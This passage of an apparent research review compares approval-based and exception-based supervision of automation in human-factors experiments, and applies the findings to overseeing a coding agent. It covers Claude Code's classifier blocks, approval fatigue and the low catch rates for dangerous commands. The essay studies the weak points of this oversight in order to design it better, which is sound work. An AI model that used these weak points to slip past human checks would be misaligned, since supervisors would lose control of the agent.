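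The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did get worse as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. Self-ratings are weak evidence throughout this field, but these came from experts and pointed in the opposite direction to the main awareness measure. With only eight crews, the study could also have missed a real loss of performance. All four scenarios involved a valve that stayed open, so only the first can have been much of a surprise.

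In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning made a more general argument that does not depend on this experiment. They said that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. The behaviour of complex systems emerges from many interacting parts, so researchers should study work in them directly instead of predicting it from laboratory tasks. This is a fair warning about applying the lumberjack effect to a payment service with dozens of connected parts. But if complex systems are that unpredictable, Jamieson and Skraaning's result from a simulated reactor is also weak evidence about a payment service.

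Other evidence from realistic settings is mixed. Balfe and colleagues compared three levels of automation in simulated railway signalling in *Impact of Automation*. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even when train services were disrupted, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. This supports the expected workload benefit and shows no sudden rise in workload during disruption. As with the nuclear valve, though, the disruption was not a breakdown of the automation.

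Accidents show that experienced people can lose track of automated systems. In Gawron's 2019 collection of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. The collection leaves out flights on which pilots noticed the problem in time, so it cannot show whether a lower level of automation would have been safer. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is still unclear how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

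### Too little to do

A supervisor who is rarely needed may also be bored. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), an MIT master's thesis, people supervised the same kind of simulated vehicle network that Cummings and colleagues had used to test faster and slower prompts. This time each session lasted four hours, the vehicles moved ten times more slowly, and there were only four targets, one becoming detectable each hour. The planner prompted people to consider a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart had complete data for 30 participants.

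Participants worked three to a room on separate missions and could use the internet, read, eat or talk. Video recordings showed that they gave the mission their full attention for 34% of the time and divided their attention between it and something else for 22%. They paid it no attention for the remaining 44%, about an hour and three-quarters. The share of time they gave it full attention declined over the session.

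Participants were busy for an average of 11.4% of the four hours, or roughly 27 minutes, although the mission required only about four and a half minutes of work (1.9%). They replanned when nobody had asked them to, created extra searches and edited targets they had already labelled. People prompted every 30 minutes were about as busy in total as people prompted every ten, because they made up the difference with unprompted work.

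Participants who did more of this extra activity found targets sooner and were better at destroying hostile ones, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets, which the automation mostly handled on its own. A bored programmer who looks around might similarly catch a real mistake or interrupt a repair that was going well.

People who paid more attention tended to do better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and just short of statistical significance. They may also have been more capable or motivated to begin with. Hart found no general drop in performance compared with the earlier, busier experiment, although participants did better in some respects and worse in others. The comparison is rough because the missions differed in length and pace as well as workload. The experiment also could not compare different amounts of total work, because all three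 groups ended up equally busy.

Underload in this experiment therefore reduced attention more clearly than it reduced performance. With only four targets in four hours, participants had few chances to miss something serious. But a supervisor who looks elsewhere 44% of the time is likely to be slow to notice a problem that triggers no alert. Participants also probably had more reason to pay attention than people in many workplaces, because they knew they were on camera and the best performer stood to win a $250 gift card.

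### Is the middle of the scale enough?

An intermediate level of automation may keep people better informed than full automation does and less busy than manual work does. Endsley and Kiris's results supported this compromise, since awareness suffered less when people kept some control. But the 2014 analysis of pooled experiments found no level of automation low enough to bring the benefits without the risks. Each increase in automation seemed to improve routine performance and raise the risk of trouble after a breakdown. The analysis recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failed takeover would be serious.

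The National Academies concluded that intermediate levels of automation give people better awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. The committee expects supervisors of highly automated systems to be looking elsewhere most of the time, and asks for better ways to alert them to unusual events and help them catch up quickly. Making the system's workings more visible won't achieve this by itself, because it helps only once the person is looking. On the eighth night, the programmer was asleep and could not have used a detailed live display of the agent's plan, but an alarm when the agent stopped halfway, with a short account of what it had changed and what remained undone, might have helped.

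## Experiments that compare asking for approval with acting

Most of the experiments behind the lumberjack effect varied how much of a task people did themselves. The programmer has a narrower choice, between approving each of the agent's actions beforehand and letting the agent act, objecting only if something looks wrong. The few experiments that compare these two arrangements nearly all use simulated drones, and their results conflict.

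An early experiment favoured asking for approval. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise up to four simulated aircraft under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent produced the highest situation awareness and the best performance. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues give a likely reason in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022): manual control did not relieve people of any work, while management by exception left them too far removed from the decisions.

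Ruff and other colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004, but later researchers disagree about what it found. Cummings and Mitchell report no difference between consent and exception, while Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, reports that exception led to higher workload and poorer performance. Cummings and Mitchell also object that both experiments applied a single level of automation to everything from steering the aircraft to managing the mission, so the advantage of consent in the 2002 experiment could have come from any of these jobs.

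### Does asking take more effort?

Rebensky and colleagues gave each participant four five-minute missions with four simulated drones. The drones flew themselves along set routes and photographed soldiers, who had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end the participant chose a route free of enemies for a convoy. The drones did a different amount of the labelling in each mission. The table gives the averages for 41 people.

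| Arrangement | What the drone did on finding a soldier | What the participant did | Workload (0–100) | Soldiers correctly identified | People who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reported the find | Chose a label and confirmed it | 61.2 | 84.3% | 4 |
| Advice | Suggested a label | Chose a label and confirmed it | 60.8 | 85.0% | 0 |
| Consent | Filled in a label | Confirmed or changed the label | 54.0 | 89.1% | 1 |
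| Veto | Filled in a label and confirmed it | Could change the label afterwards | 52.6 | 88.5% | 2 |

The drone recorded its label before the participant could object, so "veto" here means reversal, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Under consent and veto, workload was significantly lower and people identified more soldiers correctly than under manual or advice. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on either measure. Most of the drop in workload came between advice and consent, even though both gave people the same information and required them to respond to every soldier. Under consent, the label was already filled in, so people usually only had to confirm it. Veto, which removed the requirement to confirm, lowered workload by only another 1.5 points.

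One reason may be that people kept checking the drones' labels. One participant said the veto mission felt rushed because of the need to go back and confirm them. Average distress was also slightly higher under veto than under consent, though not significantly, and some participants disliked having the drones decide first.

In Reynolds's experiment, people checked the software's choices so consistently that working under consent and working under exception became almost the same task. Twenty-four students each flew one simulated mission under each arrangement. Software marked vehicles as threats in 15 aerial images per mission, and it was right 80% of the time. Under consent, each image waited until the student accepted or corrected the software's choice. Under exception, the software went ahead with its choice after 15 seconds unless the student acted first or pressed a button for more time.

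Average workload did not differ significantly between consent (37.8 out of 100) and exception (38.6). But students dealt with each image in under four seconds on average, long before the software could act, and no student let it act more than once. Reynolds had offered $100 to the best performer, which may have discouraged students from leaving images to the software. Most of them also thought the automatic option was more of a nuisance than a help. The result therefore provides little evidence about supervisors who let the machine go ahead, though it does show that a veto period saves no work if the supervisor never lets it run out.

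*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compared requests with full autonomy. The 33 participants watched videos of a driverless ground vehicle following a route, with a drone scouting about ten seconds ahead. In one mission of about ten minutes, the vehicle stopped ten times and asked whether to continue by itself or hand over control. This resembles an approval request, except that refusing meant taking the controls. In the other mission, the vehicle stopped, then drove on without asking, and participants could not intervene.

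Participants rated mental demand about the same with requests (6.27 out of 20) as without (6.46, *p* = 0.952). But they felt more responsible for the outcome when the vehicle asked them (3.85 out of 7) than when it did not (2.94).

The requests in this experiment required unusually little effort. Participants took an average of 3.6 seconds to decide, so ten requests filled about 36 seconds, or 6% of the mission. Their only other task was to watch, and the video ended as soon as they answered, so someone who chose to take over never had to drive. They rated their workload on a single question from the NASA-TLX. Andersson and Othman warn against reading much into the workload result for several of these reasons. The experiment suggests that an occasional quick question is little burden to someone who is already watching, but this may not hold for the programmer, who is busy writing a design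 document.

#### Acting compared with doing it by hand

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report the MIT drone experiment on waiting times in full, including its results for workload, awareness and errors. Of the four versions tested, the one in which drones attacked unless the person vetoed the attack had the shortest total waiting time. In the harder mission, it also scored significantly better than the version with schedule recommendations.

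Participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between versions. The researchers also timed answers to questions sent by chat, assuming that a person with attention to spare answers sooner. People with self-firing drones answered about as slowly as people working from a plain table of times, and more slowly than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues think the people with self-firing drones were making an extra mental effort to keep up with actions they were not carrying out themselves.

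None of the four versions asked for consent. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, management by consent, because they considered it similar to the levels they tested. One version used management by exception, and in the other three people armed and fired the weapons themselves. The experiment therefore compares management by exception with people doing the work themselves, and doesn't show whether asking for consent would have been better or worse.

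This also weakens the contradiction that Cummings and Mitchell see between their results and Ruff's. They treat the version with recommendations as the closest to management by consent, and note that it performed worst. But that version recommended changes to the schedule and left people to fire the weapons, so its poor scheduling advice is weak evidence against having a system ask permission to act.

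### Which mistakes people catch

In each mission, Rebensky's drones overlooked two soldiers and, except under manual control, mislabelled two others. As the drones did more of the labelling, participants left more of the wrong labels uncorrected, with the most under veto. Participants also found the fewest overlooked soldiers under veto, although they had the least labelling to do. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that participants became complacent.

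The practical difference between consent and veto was small, though, with average scores of 89.1% and 88.5%. If the score covers all 26 soldiers in a mission, a participant who did nothing under veto would have scored 22 out of 26, or about 85%. On that assumption, people in both conditions made up for roughly one of the four mistakes per mission, after subtracting any they introduced. Rebensky and colleagues also report no significance tests for the two kinds of catch, and too few people chose a wrong route for those numbers to mean much.

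The researchers excluded six people whose trust in the drones was unusually high or low, judged partly by how often those people took photographs by hand. This could also have affected the results, because people who check everything or nothing are among those most likely to respond differently to consent and veto.

Reynolds's students caught a much larger share of mistakes than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The students handled about 95.5% of images correctly under both arrangements, although the software was right only 80% of the time. If one image in five needed correcting, they must have corrected at least three-quarters of those. They had three advantages that a programmer reading `python3 setup.py` lacks: they had a prize to win, they saw mistakes often, and in most images they could tell a threat from a harmless vehicle at a glance.

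#### Wrongly saying no

A person who must approve an action can also stop a good action. Andersson and Othman analysed eight of each participant's ten requests, and the road was clear in all eight. In half of them, the drone's earlier picture wrongly showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. Participants took over in 32% of those cases, and in 8% of the cases where the picture was accurate. Overall, about one in five of these requests ended in an unnecessary takeover, whereas the fully autonomous vehicle drove on.

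Caution was reasonable when the two views disagreed, since the participants could not be sure the road was clear. But these takeovers are a drawback of asking for approval, and the workload rating did not reflect it because nobody had to drive afterwards. Similarly, a programmer who refuses a harmless command because it looks alarming then has to do the job by hand. Comparisons of consent and exception that count only the bad actions people stop will make asking look better than it is.

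#### Firing on the wrong target

In the MIT experiment, commanders sometimes cancelled a target during the mission. A participant who missed the message could destroy the cancelled target or let a drone do it. This happened eight times, seven of them in the harder mission. It was more common with self-firing drones than in the two versions where people had a timeline but fired the weapons themselves. Cummings and Mitchell suggest automation bias as an explanation, which they describe as a failure to look for evidence against the computer's recommendation.

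The evidence for this is thin. The difference between versions was far from significant (*p* = 0.878), and each version had only three participants. People using the plain table did at least as badly, although they fired every weapon themselves and had no automatic firing to defer to. Distraction or overload could explain their mistakes and perhaps some of the other participants' mistakes.

People with self-firing drones also correctly cancelled 13 attacks. They used the veto button for only five of these, and for the rest they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood the situation and were not just clicking whenever a box appeared. Counting only vetoes can therefore understate supervision, since it would have missed more than half of these interventions.

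Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable where a mistaken action would have very serious consequences, such as releasing a weapon, but more acceptable for reconnaissance. This advice is sensible, though the fact that a launched missile can't be taken back supports it more strongly than the eight mistakes among 12 people do. A coding agent's designer could apply the same reasoning to deleting a database that has no backup.

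### How much people know

These experiments give much less information about awareness. Rebensky and colleagues did not measure it, although they describe the uncorrected mistakes under veto as an out-of-the-loop problem. People may have missed the mistakes because they had lost track of the mission, or they may have understood the mission but not bothered to check the labels.

Reynolds's students rated their own awareness at 4.15 out of 5 under consent and 4.19 under exception. Reynolds notes that students who missed an event usually never learned that they had. Andersson and Othman asked about awareness only once, after both missions, so their ratings cannot show whether requests made a difference. They recommend a vehicle that asks for help partly because asking should keep people alert, but their experiment did not test that.

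Of these four experiments, only the MIT one compared awareness between arrangements using a measure other than participants' own ratings. Contrary to the usual expectation, comprehension of the current situation was highest among people whose drones fired on their own. The ability to anticipate what would happen next did not differ between arrangements.

The scoring probably favored the self-firing version. Observers inferred what participants understood from events in the mission, including how long drones waited at targets because someone had lost track of them. A drone that fires automatically cannot wait for an order that a person has forgotten to give. Mitchell and colleagues also sent participants questions about the situation by chat, but the replies did not agree with the observers' scores, and the researchers discarded those replies. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the same statistics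 to the chat questions, which does not fit the more detailed account in the earlier report.

Many people who had a timeline and fired the weapons themselves looked almost only at the timeline, because it showed when to act. They seldom looked at the map and often sent drones straight through areas where enemies could hit the drones. People with only a table had to keep comparing it with a clock on the map screen, so they saw the map regularly. People whose drones fired on their own needed the timeline less and had more time to look around.

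Taking an action out of people's hands may therefore have improved their awareness of everything else, at least for half an hour. Approval requests could narrow a programmer's attention as the timeline did, if the programmer looks only at the line of text that needs an answer. But this is a conjecture from observations of very few people, and Ruff's 2002 result is evidence against it, since awareness was highest under consent.

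### Who is supervising

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, tested RoboLeader, a US Army Research Laboratory agent that plans routes and coordinates a team of robots. The person works with RoboLeader instead of managing each robot separately. In the simulation, participants managed a convoy's route while looking for targets and keeping track of their surroundings.

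More autonomy improved performance and reduced workload overall, but not everyone benefited. People with good spatial ability did worse at the highest level of autonomy. Those with poor spatial ability kept improving as autonomy increased, and RoboLeader brought their awareness nearly up to that of people with good spatial ability. Only people who considered themselves good at controlling their attention gained from more autonomy.

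Choosing the highest level of autonomy because it had the best average results would make the job harder for some of the people best equipped to do it. Wright and colleagues therefore conclude that more autonomy is not always better and that there is an optimal level. With a coding agent, an experienced programmer may similarly lose more than a beginner by not making the decisions, although this experiment looked at spatial ability, not programming skill, and its participants wrote no code.

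In the other experiments, workload also depended on the person. Reynolds's flight students rated their workload at 27 out of 100 on average, while students of air traffic control rated the same missions at 46. The difference between the three groups of students just missed statistical significance, and each group had only eight people. Even so, the 19-point gap is far larger than the gap between consent and exception, which was less than one point. In Andersson and Othman's experiment, people who played video games rated mental demand two to three points lower than people who did not, while requests made a difference of only 0.2 points on the same scale.

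### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in many ways besides who made the decision. The table covers the four whose conditions can be compared in detail.

| Experiment | Arrangements | Requests per minute | Other tasks | Machine's reliability | Workload | Awareness | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebensky and colleagues | Manual, advice, consent, veto | About 5, except under veto | Finding overlooked soldiers, choosing a route | About 92% | Lower under consent and veto, with no significant difference between the two | Not measured | Most uncorrected under veto |
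| Reynolds | Consent, exception | 15 images per mission | Intruding aircraft, a status light | 80% | No significant difference | Self-rated, no significant difference | At least three-quarters corrected under both |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Firing by hand, exception | No approval requests; up to 1.3 chances to veto under exception | Changing routes, answering chat questions | Followed fixed rules, but could fire on a cancelled target | No significant difference in ratings | Comprehension highest under exception, as scored by observers | Eight wrong strikes, no significant difference |
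| Andersson and Othman | Takeover requests, full autonomy | About 1 | None | Drone's picture wrong in half the analysed cases | No significant difference | Self-rated, not compared | About one needless takeover in five requests |

The rate of requests probably explains some of the disagreement, though this is an inference from comparing separate experiments. At one request a minute, the people watching the ground vehicle spent only 6% of their time on requests, so removing the requests could not have reduced their workload much. Rebensky's participants had 24 labels to confirm in five minutes, which would have taken up 40% of the mission if each label took five seconds. In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, which varied only the rate of prompts, a higher rate also made people busier.

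But the rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Rebensky's veto arrangement removed all 24 compulsory confirmations and workload barely changed. What people did when they no longer had to answer may matter more. Reynolds's students went on answering every request, some of Rebensky's participants rechecked the drones' labels, and people with self-firing drones seem to have worked to keep up with them. Letting a machine act saves effort only if the supervisor stops checking, and a supervisor who stops checking will catch fewer mistakes. On this reading, consent and exception require similar amounts of work, but the work is easier to neglect under exception.

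Competing work would make that neglect more tempting, as it did in the 1993 experiment on complacency. The extra tasks in these experiments were mostly parts of the same mission, so switching to one did not take people's attention far from the drones. The people watching the ground vehicle had no other task. Each approval request would probably disrupt a programmer with a design document to finish more than it disrupted these participants. Without requests, the programmer would also probably check the agent less than the participants checked the drones.

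The missions were also short. Those with a reported length lasted between five and 30 minutes, and nobody answered more than about 24 consent requests in one mission. Anthropic's testers had their lowest catch rate after 50 or more prompts, so these experiments tested consent before much approval fatigue could set in. They also tested exception before people had much reason to stop watching, since people need more than a five-minute mission to become as relaxed about a machine as the programmer was after a week of successful repairs.

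Mistakes were also common. Rebensky told participants that the drones were right about 90% of the time, and two wrong labels appeared in every five-minute mission that had automatic labelling. Reynolds's software was wrong about one image in five. Given the low-prevalence effect, these experiments probably overstate the share of mistakes a supervisor would catch if only one action in 200 were harmful. It is hard to predict whether supervisors would miss more of these rare mistakes under consent or under exception. Consent requires them to answer every request, but they may answer without looking, and exception doesn't require them to look.

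## Changing the level of autonomy during the work

The experiments on consent and exception kept one arrangement for a whole mission, but the best arrangement may change within an hour. The programmer can answer approval requests much more easily while waiting for a colleague to call back than halfway through writing a paragraph of the design document. The agent also needs closer checking after two mistakes than after a morning without any. Under adaptive autonomy, the system responds to such differences by changing its own level of autonomy during the work, while under adaptable autonomy the person changes it. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) lists who decides when to invoke automation among a designer's main choices.

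### Triggers and rules

An adaptive system repeatedly checks for a trigger, applies a rule, changes its level of autonomy if the rule requires it, and tells the person. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes several kinds of trigger, which designers can combine. One kind is an event. For example, an aircraft may switch on all its defences when an attack starts. Event rules are simple, but designers have to foresee the events, and the rules don't account for how well the person is coping. A system can instead respond to the individual by measuring their performance or physiological state, such as heart rate. Or it can use a model that predicts when people will struggle, which needs no sensors but treats everyone alike.

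Claude Code has an event rule under which the agent may return to asking the user for approval if auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic. The trigger is the agent's difficulty, not the user's. False alarms alone would rarely set it off, because at the rate Anthropic measured in March, when the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, twenty blocks would take about 5,000 ordinary actions. But when the requests resume, they may reach someone who has not looked at the work for hours.

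### A worked example

Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) tested SAHRTA, an adaptive system that responds to a person's workload, on people supervising a simulated aircraft. Participants kept a target in the crosshairs, reset lights and gauges, balanced fuel tanks and answered radio calls. Each task had its own screen, and participants had to walk between the screens.

1. Sensors recorded signals such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, neural networks used the last thirty seconds of data to estimate several kinds of workload, including cognitive, physical and speech workload. The system combined these into a total and classed it as underload, normal load or overload.
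2. Another network used the last three sets of estimates to predict the person's performance one minute ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. If the prediction fell below 0.70, or the last three totals all showed overload, the system automated every task the person was not working on. If the prediction rose above 0.85, or the last three totals all showed underload, it handed all the tasks back.
4. An icon on each screen turned green if the system was doing that task.

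The gap between 0.70 and 0.85 keeps the system from switching constantly. With a single threshold of 0.70, predictions of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.69 would turn the automation on, off and on again within seconds. With the gap, it turns on at 0.69 and stays on until the prediction passes 0.85. Waiting for three matching totals serves the same purpose, but it is a weaker safeguard than it looks because three estimates in a row draw on only forty seconds of data and share twenty of them, so one burst of talking could affect all three. The rules can also conflict, because someone who is overloaded but performing very well meets one condition for automating tasks and another for handing them back.

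In a pilot study, ten people worked without SAHRTA and eight with it, for about 52 minutes each. During the busiest periods, those with SAHRTA rated their workload at 15.2 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 18.7 for the others. The difference was statistically significant, although the test seems to have counted each person's repeated ratings as if they came from different people. The two groups' ratings after the whole session were almost identical.

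Performance in the busiest periods averaged 0.56 without SAHRTA and 0.77 when it automated tasks. It averaged 0.72 when SAHRTA automated nothing extra and only changed how it communicated, for example by letting people retune the radio by voice, and 0.66 when SAHRTA did both. Heard and colleagues warn that these scores are not fully comparable because people had different tasks to do. The voice control was also simulated, on the assumption that everyone named the right frequency. Still, the result suggests that a system can sometimes relieve a busy person without taking away any decisions.

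### How adaptation goes wrong

A system can misread the kind of workload a person has. Heard and colleagues give the example of someone trying to pass on urgent information while alarms sound. A system that measures only mental effort might automate another task, when silencing the alarm and showing it on a screen would help more. The effect on workload can also depend on the kind of help. In an experiment in *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013), adaptive automation reduced workload for people who received auditory alerts but increased it for people who received automated driving.

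Changing the level of autonomy too often causes what researchers call a yo-yo effect. Each change makes the person work out again which tasks are theirs, so a system meant to reduce workload can add to it. If the system changes too slowly, for example because it checks only every five minutes, someone can be overloaded for five minutes before it responds. Heard and colleagues say that the right speed probably depends on the task, and that designers need data from real work to find it.

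The person may also lose track of the agent's current level of autonomy. If the programmer thinks the agent is running alone when it is waiting for an answer, work stalls. It is much worse to think the agent will ask before deleting anything when it has stopped asking. A small icon may not prevent these mistakes, since a programmer busy enough to trigger the change is also likely to miss it.

Switching from fully manual to fully automatic control will probably end a person's overload, but it may overshoot and leave them with too little to do. Smaller steps avoid this but take longer to help. Heard and colleagues argue that a continuous estimate of workload can show how large a change to make. SAHRTA's rule, however, automated all the neglected tasks at once and handed everything back at once, rather than using the estimate to set the size of each change.

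Underload is also harder to correct. In the quiet periods, SAHRTA gave people back the job of tracking the target, but its estimate of their total workload rose only from 9.8 to 10.6 out of 62. It could not create radio calls for them to answer. A coding agent could give an underloaded programmer unnecessary approval requests, but the programmer would learn to stop reading them.

The usual rule of giving an agent more autonomy when the person is busy has a further problem when applied to approval requests. The agent's actions are no safer when the programmer is busy, but asking less often removes a check just when the programmer is least likely to notice a mistake some other way.

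### Varying the level and the time

Changing the level of automation during a task requires deciding how much to automate and for how long. Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied these separately in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*. A computer helped people with a simulated control task at a low, intermediate or high level of automation for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and they did the task by hand for the rest. They also had a secondary monitoring task.

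The level of automation mainly affected awareness and performance on the main task. Awareness was higher at intermediate levels, but performance was best at low ones, so the extra awareness did not bring better results. The share of time under automation mainly affected reported workload and the secondary task, which people did better as the share rose. Low-level automation was best for performance overall, but not when combined with the longest automated periods, even though those periods were otherwise the best.

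This suggests that letting the agent work alone for more of the day would free up the programmer's time, while the programmer's awareness would depend more on what the agent does while working alone. However, the shares of time in the experiment were set in advance, so it shows what can happen when control alternates, but not whether a system can pick the right moments to switch.

### Helping people who miss changes

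Parasuraman and colleagues tested a trigger for changing the level of autonomy. Each of 16 people supervised a drone and a ground vehicle in a series of five-minute missions. They identified 20 targets from the drone's images, dealt with seven stops by the ground vehicle, listened for their radio call sign and answered questions about the situation. They also had to press a key whenever a unit moved on the map, which happened four times in each half of the mission.

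In some missions, people worked without automation throughout. In others, a program took over identifying targets halfway through, regardless of how the person performed. In the adaptive missions, it took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. A spoken and written message announced the change. The table gives the averages, and its first two rows cover the second half of the mission. People rated their workload at the end.

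| Measure | No automation | Automation for everyone | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between 58.2% and 65.6%. Both kinds of automation therefore lowered workload and raised awareness. This fits the National Academies' conclusion that automation that helps people gather and interpret information does the least harm to awareness. However, nobody in this experiment had to take over after the program failed.

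Parasuraman and colleagues also conclude that adaptive automation was better than giving everyone the same help. This is hard to accept because they report that the program took over in all but four of the 64 adaptive missions, so people received the same help as in the other automated missions about 94% of the time. Even if the people in those four missions had gone from noticing no changes to noticing every one, the average would have risen by only about six percentage points, not 15. The results were also the same when the researchers excluded the participants who had gone without help. Something other than the choice of whom to help must explain most of the difference, and it may have been chance.

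The trigger was also very imprecise. Someone who notices half of all map changes on average will notice fewer than two out of four about 31% of the time, and would then get help for no good reason. More observations would make the trigger more reliable but slower.

Poor awareness can call for opposite responses, depending on its cause. These participants missed changes because they had too much to do, so more automation helped. A programmer who has ignored the agent for a week also has poor awareness, but needs to look at the work again, which more automation would make less likely. A system that measures only awareness cannot distinguish these cases, so newer research combines several measures. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues present a simulation for studying how to adjust autonomy to factors such as workload, fatigue, trust and awareness, but so far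 they have only pilot data.

### An agent that adapts to the situation

An agent can also base its level on the task and on what its partner is doing, without measuring anyone's heart rate. Salikutluk and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*, propose five criteria for such changes:

- how confident the agent is that it can do the subtask correctly
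- how serious it would be if the subtask failed
- what the agent believes the person is doing, can see and intends to do next
- whether the agent or the person is better at the subtask
- whether the change would require the person to act differently.

They tested rules based on these criteria in a computer game. A person and a simulated robot shared an office, where they filed documents, shelved books and answered the door to deliveries. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch their labels. The situational agent brought a label if it was confident about which one the person needed, and asked if it was unsure. It answered the door without asking, but if the person was better placed to do so, it suggested that they go.

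Fifty people took part, ten with each of five agents, and each person played three eight-minute trials. The table shows what the agents did when they detected a reason to change their own task. The message counts are averages calculated from the published totals.

| Agent's autonomy | Response | Mean score | Commands from the person per trial | Messages inviting an answer per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
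| None | Carried on or stood idle | 206 | 30 | 0 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197.4 | 31 | 73 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited | 203.3 | 19 | 38 |
| High | Acted and informed the person | 210.9 | 16 | 5 |
| Situational | Varied | 220 | 17.5 | 21 |

According to the abstract, teams with the situational agent performed best, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant. The gap between the situational and high-autonomy agents was about nine points, less than the value of two shelved books. Teams with either of these agents accepted significantly more deliveries than teams whose agents had no, low or moderate autonomy. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from letting the agent answer the door, which a fixed rule could allow.

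The results show the drawbacks of asking more clearly. The low-autonomy agent asked for instructions about nine times a minute, and people answered only 27% of its messages. Some said they missed messages because they were concentrating on their own work. The situational agent sent 45% fewer messages than the moderate agent, which always waited for consent. People accepted 42% of the situational agent's suggestions and 66% of the moderate agent's, so the situational agent did not simply leave out suggestions people would have rejected. People particularly disliked suggestions that they change their own plans.

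Mistakes in this game had minor consequences, because a person who received the wrong label could usually pick a document to match it. Salikutluk and colleagues suggest that adaptation may help more where errors matter more. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and it did not measure workload directly.

### Letting the person choose

Adaptable autonomy avoids some of these problems. The programmer doesn't need sensors to know about the deadline, or that this afternoon's code is a throwaway experiment. A person who has just changed the level is also less likely to be confused about it. People's preferences seem broadly sensible, too. In an interview study by Hauptman and colleagues, which Salikutluk and colleagues cite, people preferred more autonomy for low-risk work and more control when the stakes were high.

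The main objection to having people change the level themselves is that they need to do it most when they are too busy. They have to notice that the current level no longer suits the work, and someone who is overloaded or has stopped paying attention may not notice. Making the change is rarely difficult, since Claude Code users can switch modes with a single keyboard shortcut.

Choosing a level before the busy period starts would partly answer this objection, but people often leave settings alone. In Clare and colleagues' drone experiment, people who could adjust how often the planner prompted them tended to stay near the starting value. In a study of software that helped people switch electricity tariffs, also cited by Salikutluk and colleagues, half of the participants kept the lowest level of autonomy, half chose a semi-autonomous setting, and none chose full autonomy. When people do change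 a setting, the change can outlast the reason for it. A programmer who allows all Python scripts during a busy afternoon may still be allowing them months later.

The two approaches can work together. The person could set the highest level of autonomy they will accept, and the system could move below it when it runs into trouble but never above it. The programmer would then get some unexpected requests, but the agent would never stop asking without the programmer's knowledge.

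### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people use adaptable autonomy outside the laboratory. New users of Claude Code let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

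Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This interpretation is reasonable, because a user who has to approve each command can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who has turned approval off has to interrupt. For the same reason, though, some of the rise in interruptions may replace refusals rather than reflect more supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more cautiously, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

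Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance.

The two trends may involve different people. The users who interrupt most could be those who still approve every command. People who reach 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up after ten, so the figures do not show how any one person changed.

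The number of interventions is an ambiguous measure. The same article reports that Anthropic's own staff intervened less over time, from 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this decrease as good news and the increase among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations could be right. The study shows that supervision changes with experience, but not that it improves, because neither number measures how many harmful actions people stopped or missed.

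The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have been stopping at the right moments.

### When to take control back

A person who has delegated a task also needs a rule for taking it back. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) base their rule on the agent's recent mistakes. One mistake can be a sign of more to come, because an agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the results of that edit may mislead it again.

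They represent this with a Hawkes process, a mathematical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. With one type of mistake and a simple form of decay, it looks like this:

mistake rate = *μ* + (1 − *e*) × (sum of *α* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) over past mistakes).

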